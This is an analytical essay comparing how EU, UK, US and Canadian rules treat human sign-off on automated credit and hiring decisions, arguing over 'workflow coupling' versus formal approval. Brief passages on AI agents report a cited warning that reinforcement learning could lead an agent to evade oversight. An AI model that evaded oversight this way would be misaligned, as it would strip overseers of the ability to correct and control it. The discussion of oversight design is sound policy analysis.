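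The literal test gives (a) and (b) the same result, as most autonomy scales do. WP251 can distinguish them, but only after someone has looked at how the clerk in (b) works. A clerk who opens the bank statements and sometimes writes the justification for a loan is a decision-maker, unlike one who confirms letters without reading the files. The lender could employ both clerks in the same office with the same software.

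The *SCHUFA* test is hard to apply to version (a). Suppose that, before seeing any scores, the clerk records "refuse" for most applicants who turn out to have low ones. Low scores would precede nearly every refusal letter without causing many of them. On a literal reading of "in almost all cases", the agency would be making automated decisions even though the clerk had judged each applicant independently. The phrase "draws strongly" supports the opposite conclusion, and the clerk's recorded first judgements give the lender good evidence for it.

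Version (c) is the riskiest for the lender. If the clerk opens 30% of the files, no human takes part in the decisions on the other 70%. The lender would find it hard to argue that the clerk's right to stop those letters counts as involvement in the decisions. It would need one of the Article 22 exceptions and would have to give applicants the safeguards that go with it.

### The proposed amendment

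The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only in the listed cases, which would still be a contract, a law or explicit consent.

The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two forms are logically close, since a decision allowed only in three cases is forbidden in all others. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and in *SCHUFA* the court derived the prohibition from the wording that the Commission wanted to remove.

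The Commission's other change, which would probably matter more in practice, would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the current guidance in WP251, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A lender with enough clerks to decide applications would find it hard to meet that standard, but under the Commission's text, having those clerks would no longer prevent its automated decisions from counting as necessary.

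The member states, negotiating in the Council, returned to the older structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to that structure. A later Council of the EU (2026) draft, dated 21 May, restored the wording that a person "shall have the right not to be subject to" such a decision. It kept the three exceptions and the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

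The May draft kept the Commission's point about contracts. Under its explanatory recital, a controller, the organisation responsible for the data, may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should use the least intrusive one. This comparison covers only automated methods, so it would not require a lender to have a clerk make the decision instead.

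In June the Council removed the package from its agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to the industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council announced a common position on 21 October in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that the Council would negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission. The May text was a negotiating draft, so its wording on Article 22 indicates the Council's direction but may differ from the final mandate.

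In the Parliament, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. It largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members discussed the joint draft on 13 July, and Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that negotiations on amendments would follow after the summer. Members tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that grades them on their proposals. That many amendments could change the draft a great deal, so it is weaker evidence of the Parliament's eventual position than the May text is of the Council's.

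Article 22 therefore still applied in its original wording in late 2026. The Commission's text and the Council's May draft both keep the phrase "based solely on automated processing", and neither defines how much a person must contribute for a decision to fall outside it. Both would change the conditions under which a lender may automate a refusal, but not the case law on whether a clerk's click counts as human involvement.

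The amendment could still affect how lenders use clerks. A lender that can rely on the contract exception for a fully automated refusal has less reason to pay someone just to confirm letters, although the AI Act's separate duty of human oversight may give it a reason to do so. The applicant with the irregular income might gain from the change, because an openly automated refusal would entitle her to an explanation and to human review if she contests it. Article 22 gives her neither right under version (b) if the click counts as human involvement.

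## Risk classification and human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the refusal queue is a high-risk system whether or not a clerk confirms the letters. Under Article 22 GDPR, by contrast, a person's real involvement can take a decision outside the rule. The AI Act divides its duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that buys scoring software is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027.

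### Autonomy in the definition, use in the classification

The Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but provides no scale of those levels. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read the phrase as covering everything from agents that need confirmation for each action to agents that work alone. A system's level of autonomy therefore has little bearing on whether the Act applies to it.

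Autonomy also matters in Article 14, which requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Providers have to judge the level of autonomy without an official method. A provider that used one of the usual scales would probably put versions (a) and (b) at the same level, although the context of use might still give it a reason to treat them differently.

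Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on what the system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including evaluating people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets into a university. AI systems are also high-risk if they are regulated products, or safety components of them, and need an outside safety assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on a system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider that markets a system for a high-risk use cannot avoid the high-risk class through a clause in its terms of service. The provider must classify the system before releasing it, so the class, like an SAE driving level, does not depend on how users later behave. The Commission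 adds that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change the system's purpose. Neither formal authority nor workflow coupling therefore affects classification at this stage.

### Material influence on a decision

Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This sounds like a test of coupling. In practice, a provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

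- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

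A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions. A credit score evaluates a person's economic situation, which is profiling, so no version of the refusal queue can qualify for the exemption.

For systems that do not profile people, the draft guidelines infer a system's influence on a decision from the type of output it produces. A recommendation on a specific case plays a "decisive role" and cannot count as preparation, and a tool that scores or ranks material is unlikely to be performing a narrow procedural task. Providers do not have to measure how often people follow the output, and showing that people ignore it would not change the classification. The university whose admissions officers hardly responded to a score would still have been using a high-risk system.

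Conversely, an exempt system can be tightly coupled to an action. One of the European Commission's examples is software that detects incomplete forms and starts the process of returning them to the applicant. The return follows directly from the output, so the coupling measure $K$ could be close to 1, but the software does not evaluate anyone's application. "Material influence" therefore means the effect a kind of output can be expected to have on the substance of a decision. A provider can judge this effect before release, whereas $K$ depends on workplaces that may not exist yet.

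The second and third conditions do depend on the order of work, as does the distinction between versions (a) and (b). A tool that checks a finished decision may flag contradictions or clarify the wording, but it may not offer a substantially different solution. If it reports that the decision departs from earlier ones, it must explain the discrepancy, and the human review that follows must be "meaningful and comprehensive", which a routine click would not be. Version (a) would fail both conditions even without the profiling rule, because the software can draft a refusal even after the clerk has recorded "grant".

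Providers also cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring a human to take part. Human involvement helps only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. Providers cannot obtain an exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts either. The draft guidelines treat components that together materially influence individual decisions as one system, and they apply the same principle to AI agents that work together. For example, a supplier could not sell the scoring model separately from the letter-writing software and call the letter-writing software clerical.

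Providers assess their own exemptions, which they must document and register in an EU database. National authorities can challenge the result and penalize deliberate misclassification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to remove the summary of the provider's reasons from the registration. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public can see only which condition for exemption a provider relies on.

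### What providers must build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. A provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 14(4), it must enable the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
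- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

The last two items concern a person's power over the system. A lender's software could satisfy both with an override control that no clerk ever uses. The items on understanding, monitoring and interpretation make it more likely that someone will use that power well. Only the item on automation bias directly addresses how the output influences the overseer, and it requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of that bias.

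Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output and still made more mistakes when its advice was flawed. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. They also object to placing this duty on providers, because bias depends partly on the work setting. They question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and propose that European technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. A direct rule would need an agreed measure, and two candidates, the yield rate and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, can give different results for the same clerk.

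Article 14(5) sets a stricter requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule addresses formal power by requiring their confirmation before the deployer acts, and influence by trying to secure two separate judgements.

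A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm $0.4 \times 0.4$, or 16%. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, the figure stays at 40%. Since both reviewers compare the same two faces, the true figure is probably between the two. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

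### What the organisation using the system controls

The provider designs the system, but the deployer sets many of the defaults and burdens that determine how tightly the system's outputs are tied to decisions. For example, a provider might supply a screen on which granting a loan is as easy as refusing it. The lender could then require a written justification for every grant, let outputs take effect unless a clerk vetoes them within 24 hours, or double each clerk's workload.

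Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is formal power, while competence and training help a person use it. Support could include enough time to read a file, but the article does not state this. Deployers may organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and the article does not expressly require them to find out how often reviewers defer to the system.

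The provider could close part of this gap through its instructions, which must describe the oversight measures and which the deployer must follow. It could tell lenders to have clerks record a judgement before they see the score, or to require the same justification for both outcomes. Providers may be reluctant to do so if customers prefer software with fewer conditions.

Article 27 also requires lenders themselves to assess a credit-scoring system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it for individuals. The assessment must cover how the system fits into their processes and how human oversight will work. An honest assessment of version (b) would include the justification box. But the lender writes it before any clerk has used the system, so it describes a planned workflow and contains no evidence of how clerks behave.

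A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Adding a justification box to a credit-scoring system does not alter its purpose, but it might affect compliance with Article 14 if the box discourages clerks so strongly that they can no longer oversee the system effectively. Whether the lender takes on the provider's duties could then depend on what "effectively" means.

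#### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer explain a decision based on an AI system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

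Article 86 is the provision closest to workflow coupling. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required explanations of how a person's data affected a score. An explanation under Article 86 should also cover how the score contributed to the decision, and a human sign-off does not remove the right to that explanation. The applicant with the irregular income could therefore request one under version (b), even if the clerk's click meant that Article 22 did not apply to the refusal of her application.

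The lender might reply that the score was a recommendation and that a clerk made the final decision. That describes formal authority but would tell the applicant little about the score's influence. The lender would do better to explain that the clerk saw a completed refusal first and would have had to give written reasons for approving the loan. It could also disclose how often clerks depart from low scores. The Act does not specify how much of this the lender must disclose.

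### Does effective oversight require results?

Article 14 can be read in two ways. The first is that it requires certain design features. The article addresses the provider, concerns how a system is "designed and developed", and lists things that overseers must be able to do. On this reading, a provider that supplies clear information, an override control and a safe way to stop the system would comply, even if a clerk at a lender confirms every output. An assessor can check these features before release, and the provider is not responsible for workplaces it does not run.

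On the second reading, oversight must work. The word "effectively" would add little if having a button were enough. The aim of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks, and reviewers who almost never catch an error do not serve that aim. But the Act sets no minimum success rate. Baum and Laux concede that nobody has an objective standard for "safe enough". They add that the success of oversight depends on the individual, the setting and the technology.

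A third reading fits the text better than either. The phrase "can be effectively overseen" concerns what people can achieve with a system, which a provider can test. It could recruit people like the expected users, give them the workload described in the instructions, and plant errors among the outputs. If competent testers miss nearly all the errors, the system is hard to oversee effectively, whatever controls it has. If they catch most of them, the provider has good evidence of compliance, and a lender that later triples the workload would be responsible for departing from the instructions. The test still needs a pass mark, which guidelines or technical standards could set.

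### Articles 14 and 22 compared

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 14 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The system is high-risk |
| Who must comply | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider, with related duties for the deployer under Article 26 |
| Effect of adding a human reviewer | Can take the decision outside the rule | Does not remove the duty |
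| What the affected person gains | Usually human intervention, a chance to give a view and a way to contest the decision | No individual right under Article 14 itself |

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22 seems to. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a human took part in the decision, so unthinking approval could satisfy it. Article 14 requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene. A good overseer who can stop a process may therefore protect people better than a clerk who must approve every decision but does so automatically.

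This argument is strongest for version (b), because the lender cannot use the clerk's click to escape Article 14. It is weaker as a comparison of the two laws in practice. Regulators and some courts already treat decisions with only token human involvement as solely automated under Article 22, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in the Uber case. Article 22 also lets the applicant challenge her own refusal, whereas Article 14 may reduce bad refusals overall but does not entitle any applicant to a new decision.

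The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in force, so both laws apply to the lender. In version (c), a diligent clerk might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by monitoring the system and stopping bad letters, while the refusals in unopened files remained solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. In version (b), a clerk might consider enough of each file that Article 22 would not apply, yet be unable to recognise a fault in the model. The lender would then lack effective oversight even though a human made the decisions.

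An overseer can also become less independent over time. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an intensive-care warning system and gradually adopts the system's criteria for danger. The clinician can still override the system, but may miss the same dangers it misses. The independent review of patterns they propose could help. In the refusal queue, a second team could compare a sample of refusals with decisions by clerks who had never seen the scores.

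### Applying Article 14 to agents

The Act does not define AI agents as a separate category, and many fall outside the human oversight rule in Article 14. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common uses, agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness are high-risk, but ordinary coding agents are not. The permission prompts in Claude Code and Codex are therefore generally outside the rule, even when users approve nearly all of them. The same underlying model could come under the rule if a lender used it to assess loan applicants.

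Where Article 14 does apply, its controls fit agents poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people responsible. They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked popular drinks, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked, and ended the month at a loss. There was no single wrong output for a person to override, and someone approving each sale might have found every discount reasonable.

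A stop control can prevent further harm, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent or a payment it has already made. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish oversight during a decision from periodic review, which can improve only later decisions, and from limits that people set in advance. They think advance limits may still work for agents that act too quickly or in too many places for live supervision, provided that people can inspect the results and revise the limits.

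An agent under this kind of oversight can remain tightly coupled to its actions. If a lender lets it approve loans of up to £500 without review, $K$ is close to 1 within that limit. The lender exercises oversight by choosing the limit, which caps the damage from each mistake. Article 14 therefore does not always require loose coupling, and a low yield rate cannot be the only sign of compliance. Limits set in advance can also be too broad to provide meaningful oversight, as the coding agents' allow-rules show.

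Responsibility is also harder to divide. One company may supply the underlying model and another the agent, and the lender may connect the agent to its own records and payment system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what these parties know about one another's work. The agent's provider may not know which tools the lender has connected, and the lender may not know how the model behaves with them.

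Agents may also change after release. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could lead an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Drift would also make tests of human reviewers less useful, because reviewers who caught an agent's early mistakes might miss new kinds of mistakes.

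### The timetable and the missing guidance

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union set two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with a use listed in Annex III, including credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

These dates apply to classification, Article 14 and the deployers' duties in Articles 26 and 27. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed classification rules, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Commission may also limit parts of the Act, including Article 14, for some regulated products where product law gives equivalent protection.

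The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet, so there is no case law enforcing them. The draft guidelines of May 2026 are not binding and cover only classification. The European Commission took comments on them until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. The amended Act also requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover the provider's oversight measures and the deployer's duties. In May the Commission said its guidance on these requirements was still to come.

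European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. The draft was still a confidential working document in early 2026, and Nannini and colleagues report a target of the last quarter of 2026 for completing the standards. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A standard that listed interface features would in practice favour the first reading of "effectively overseen", while one that required tests with users would favour the third. Gardhouse and colleagues caution that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on agents.

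Some systems will remain exempt from the new duties for longer. If a provider lawfully releases a scoring product before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The European Union clarified that the provider can keep selling copies of the same type and model on these terms, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore buy an older product in 2029 and move its clerks from version (a) to version (b). If that move counts as a new office procedure rather than a significant design change, the lender could tighten the coupling without bringing the system under Article 14.

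## Tests of reliance in UK, US and Canadian rules

Lawmakers outside the EU have also had to decide how much a human sign-off counts. Under UK data protection law and California's privacy rules, that depends on what the reviewer does. Under New York City's hiring rules and the US government's rules for its own agencies, it depends on how the AI output compares with the other grounds for a decision. Colorado's new law and Canada's directive for federal departments also cover systems that only assist a person.

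In version (b) of the refusal queue, a clerk can confirm a pre-filled refusal but must give written reasons for granting a loan. The table applies each rule to two such clerks. One confirms letters without opening the files, and the other reads each file but nearly always follows the score. New York's rule covers only hiring and promotion, and the US federal and Canadian rules cover only government bodies, so those rows use a similar letter to a job applicant or to someone seeking a public loan.

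| Rule | Test | Clerk confirms unread | Clerk reads, then yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | "no meaningful human involvement" | Solely automated | Unclear |
| California | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Covered | Not covered |
| New York City | Output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules human conclusions | Covered | Covered if the score outweighs every other factor |
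| Colorado | "materially influence" | Covered | Covered |
| US federal | "principal basis" | High-impact | Probably high-impact |
| Canada | Assists or replaces human judgement | Covered | Covered |

### What the reviewer must do

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Under the amended chapter, *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The law does not define "meaningful", but a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

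The answer matters less in the UK than in the EU, because a UK lender may automate a refusal without relying on a contract, a law or consent, unless it uses sensitive data or one particular legal basis for processing. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and offer her much the same safeguards as Article 22 does. If a clerk is involved, the lender doesn't have to provide these safeguards, but the refusal is usually lawful without a clerk.

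The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the authority to change it, understand the system, and consider the relevant data. These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the decision takes effect.

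A clerk who confirms letters unread fails this test. The clerk who reads them but yields is harder to classify, because the draft's test is "actual impact on the outcome" and it does not specify how much impact is enough. It also does not mention the effort needed to disagree, such as filling in the justification box in version (b). The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It will inform a statutory code that courts must take into account.

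California's regulations are more specific about the reviewer. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The regulations, as quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), count a human as involved only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, does "review and analyze" it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

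A clerk who confirms without reading does not meet the requirement to review and analyse, so the rules cover the lender's system. A clerk who studies the bank statements, would have granted the loan, and follows the score anyway meets all three requirements, so the system would fall outside the rules. With a yield rate of 0.9, the score would still determine the outcome in most cases where clerk and software disagree. An actual lender may fall outside the rules for another reason, because California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal law on financial privacy.

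Earlier drafts came closer to a test of coupling. In 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) proposed covering systems that facilitate human decisions "in whole or in part". By March 2024 the draft had narrowed this to systems that "substantially facilitate" them (CPPA, 2024). According to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*, that meant the system was a "key factor" in the person's decision. Both clerks' software would probably have met that test. The agency adopted the narrower wording in May 2025 after broad criticism.

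The regulations are final, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, so there is no record of enforcement yet. Businesses will have to let people opt out of the technology, although DLA Piper (2026) notes that a business can avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer.

### How much the output counts

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits and notify applicants, as Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* explains. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly and cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn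 from other factors, including human judgement.

A criterion's official weight can differ greatly from its effect. Suppose an automated test counts for 40% of an applicant's total mark and an interview for 60%. If interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 75 out of 100, the interview can separate two of these applicants by at most 3 points in the total. Test scores that range from 20 to 90 can separate them by up to 28 points. The test then largely determines who gets the job, although the employer can truthfully say the interview has more weight.

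The rule on overruling human conclusions is also hard to apply to version (b), because a clerk who sees the rejection letter before forming a view may have no earlier conclusion to overrule. In version (a), the clerk decides before seeing the score, so a change from "accept" to "reject" would be on record. Version (a) would therefore produce clearer evidence against the employer, even though it better protects the clerk's judgement.

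*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that US federal agencies follow, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, access to credit, housing or employment. An agency can classify AI this way "whether there is or is not human oversight". If an AI score is the main reason an agency refuses someone credit, the AI is therefore still high-impact when a clerk signs the refusal.

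If the clerk reads the file but yields to the score whenever the two conflict, the score is probably a principal basis for the decision. The wording is harder to apply when the clerk and the score usually agree, as at lender A, because either the score or the file could be the main reason for a refusal.

Agencies must test high-impact uses before deployment, complete an impact assessment, train operators and, where appropriate, offer human review and appeals to the people affected. They had until April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using a system that doesn't comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. Under the memorandum, agencies mostly enforce the rules themselves, subject to OMB's reviews.

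### Covering systems that only assist

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that their output assisted the decision and could alter its outcome. The law never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the duties to run risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

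The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including one about lending. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending" or classifying. Version (b) meets this test with either clerk. The law exempts tools that only draft or organise material for human review, so software that also scores the applicant would not qualify.

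The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" could matter for a lender whose clerks ignore the score. Under the 2024 wording, the score's potential to change a decision was enough. Under the new wording, the lender could argue that the score had no effect, and could test this by comparing clerks' decisions with and without it. A regulator could reply that no such proof is needed because the law lists scoring and recommending as ways of affecting the outcome. The attorney general may issue rules on the point, including "objective indicators" of material influence.

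Colorado tests reliance again when someone challenges a decision. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the technology's role in it. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, such as bank statements, and be someone who "does not default to the system output".

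This last condition comes closer to the yield rate than anything else in these six rules. It rules out a second clerk confirming the refusal without reading it. But the law gives no test for recognising defaulting, and a high rate of upheld refusals would not prove that it had happened. Even so, the applicant with the irregular income would get a review that starts from her bank statements.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and usually must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so few staff, the state will depend heavily on companies to decide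 correctly whether the law covers them.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist or replace the judgement of human decision-makers, so it still applies when a person signs off on a system's output. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, based on how serious and lasting the effects of its decisions could be. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

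If version (b) were used in a federal loan programme, the directive would cover it with either clerk. Its level would depend on how a refusal affects the applicant, not on how closely the clerk follows the score. If the level were high, the main safeguard would be the clerk's final decision. The directive therefore does not use formal authority to determine which systems it covers, but relies on it to control the most serious ones.

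### Employers that exempt themselves

New York City's law has the longest enforcement record of the tests for private companies, dating from July 2023, but that record is poor. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the law's definition. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the definition because managers exercise discretion does not have to publish an audit or explain its reasoning.

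For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that human discretion put theirs outside the law. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law.

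*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) helps to explain the low numbers. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits, and concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The study did not count employers, so it does not show how many exemptions were wrong.

In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. An employer that has exempted itself neither discloses its use nor posts an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical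 audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and that the city agreed to most of its recommendations.

The UK regulator, the ICO, examined how employers used their recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it engaged with described the software as decision support, because managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence indicated that they were in practice making solely automated decisions. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

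In one case study, software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, though successful candidates in the same process could receive a real human decision. The case closely resembles version (b), where the applicant with the irregular income corresponds to a red candidate.

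The employers may have been honest, since they had told managers to review candidates and each rejection did follow a manager's click. But they were describing the procedure, and the legal test concerned what managers did. The campaign group EPIC warned the ICO of a loophole in which a person presses a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions. The ICO's criteria close this loophole on paper, but it remains open in practice when an employer misjudges what its managers do.

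A more precise definition would not solve this problem on its own. If a law covered every tool with a yield rate above 50%, an employer would have to run an experiment to find out whether its tool was covered. The result could only bring the employer new duties or confirm that it had none, so it would save money by skipping the experiment and assuming that its managers exercise their own judgment.

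OMB's rules for US agencies reduce the problem by presuming that certain uses are high-impact. An official who decides that one of these uses is not high-impact must document the decision, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. The agency's chief AI officer can overturn the decision. The agency still judges itself, but it leaves a record that outsiders can question. If New York did the same, an employer that relied on its managers' discretion would have to say so publicly, and the city would know which employers to ask for evidence.

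## The case for classifying by coupling, premise by premise

New York's employers could exempt their own hiring tools partly because the city let them judge how much their managers relied on a score. Setting autonomy levels by workflow coupling would require a similar judgement for many more systems, so it needs a good argument behind it. The argument has four premises:

1. An autonomy level should say how far outcomes depend on the system and not on a person's judgement.
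2. Formal sign-off does not reliably track this.
3. Workflow coupling does track it, and people can observe it.
4. Duties tied to autonomy levels work better when the levels track it.

Therefore, workflow coupling should set the autonomy level.

The closest published rule is in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a September working draft that proposes five tiers for AI agents, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles a whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. An agent that must ask for approval counts as T2 only if its approval log records reviewers taking their time and sometimes editing or rejecting its proposals. If reviewers accept its proposals reflexively, the agent is at T3, even if its settings require approval.

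### What a level should report

Many people who use autonomy levels want them to record a formal arrangement. Zheng and colleagues tie their permission level to the accountability an organisation is willing to accept, and argue that no agent should operate above that level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* uses levels to describe where a workflow has checkpoints and who is accountable for decisions. Feng and colleagues want developers to be able to predict which agents will work well together. A group of only level 1 agents would stall, because each would wait for an operator to give it work. Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit them. A developer planning such a group needs to know whether an agent stops for an answer, and gains little from knowing how carefully people answer.

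*Mind The Gap* (2026) defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between a model's text output and the software's execution of a command, and it rejects degrees of autonomy. By this definition, version (c) of the refusal queue, which has a veto window, is autonomous, while version (b), which has a gate, is not. The definition is easy to apply and marks a real difference, but it classifies a system the same way whether the clerk studies every file or none.

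Premise 1 is therefore too broad. A level can show engineers where an agent pauses without measuring anyone's influence. The premise is plausible only where people treat the level as evidence of what a person contributes, for example when a regulator accepts weaker safeguards because a clerk approves each refusal. With that limit, the argument is a reason not to accept formal levels as proof of human judgement, but not a reason to abolish them.

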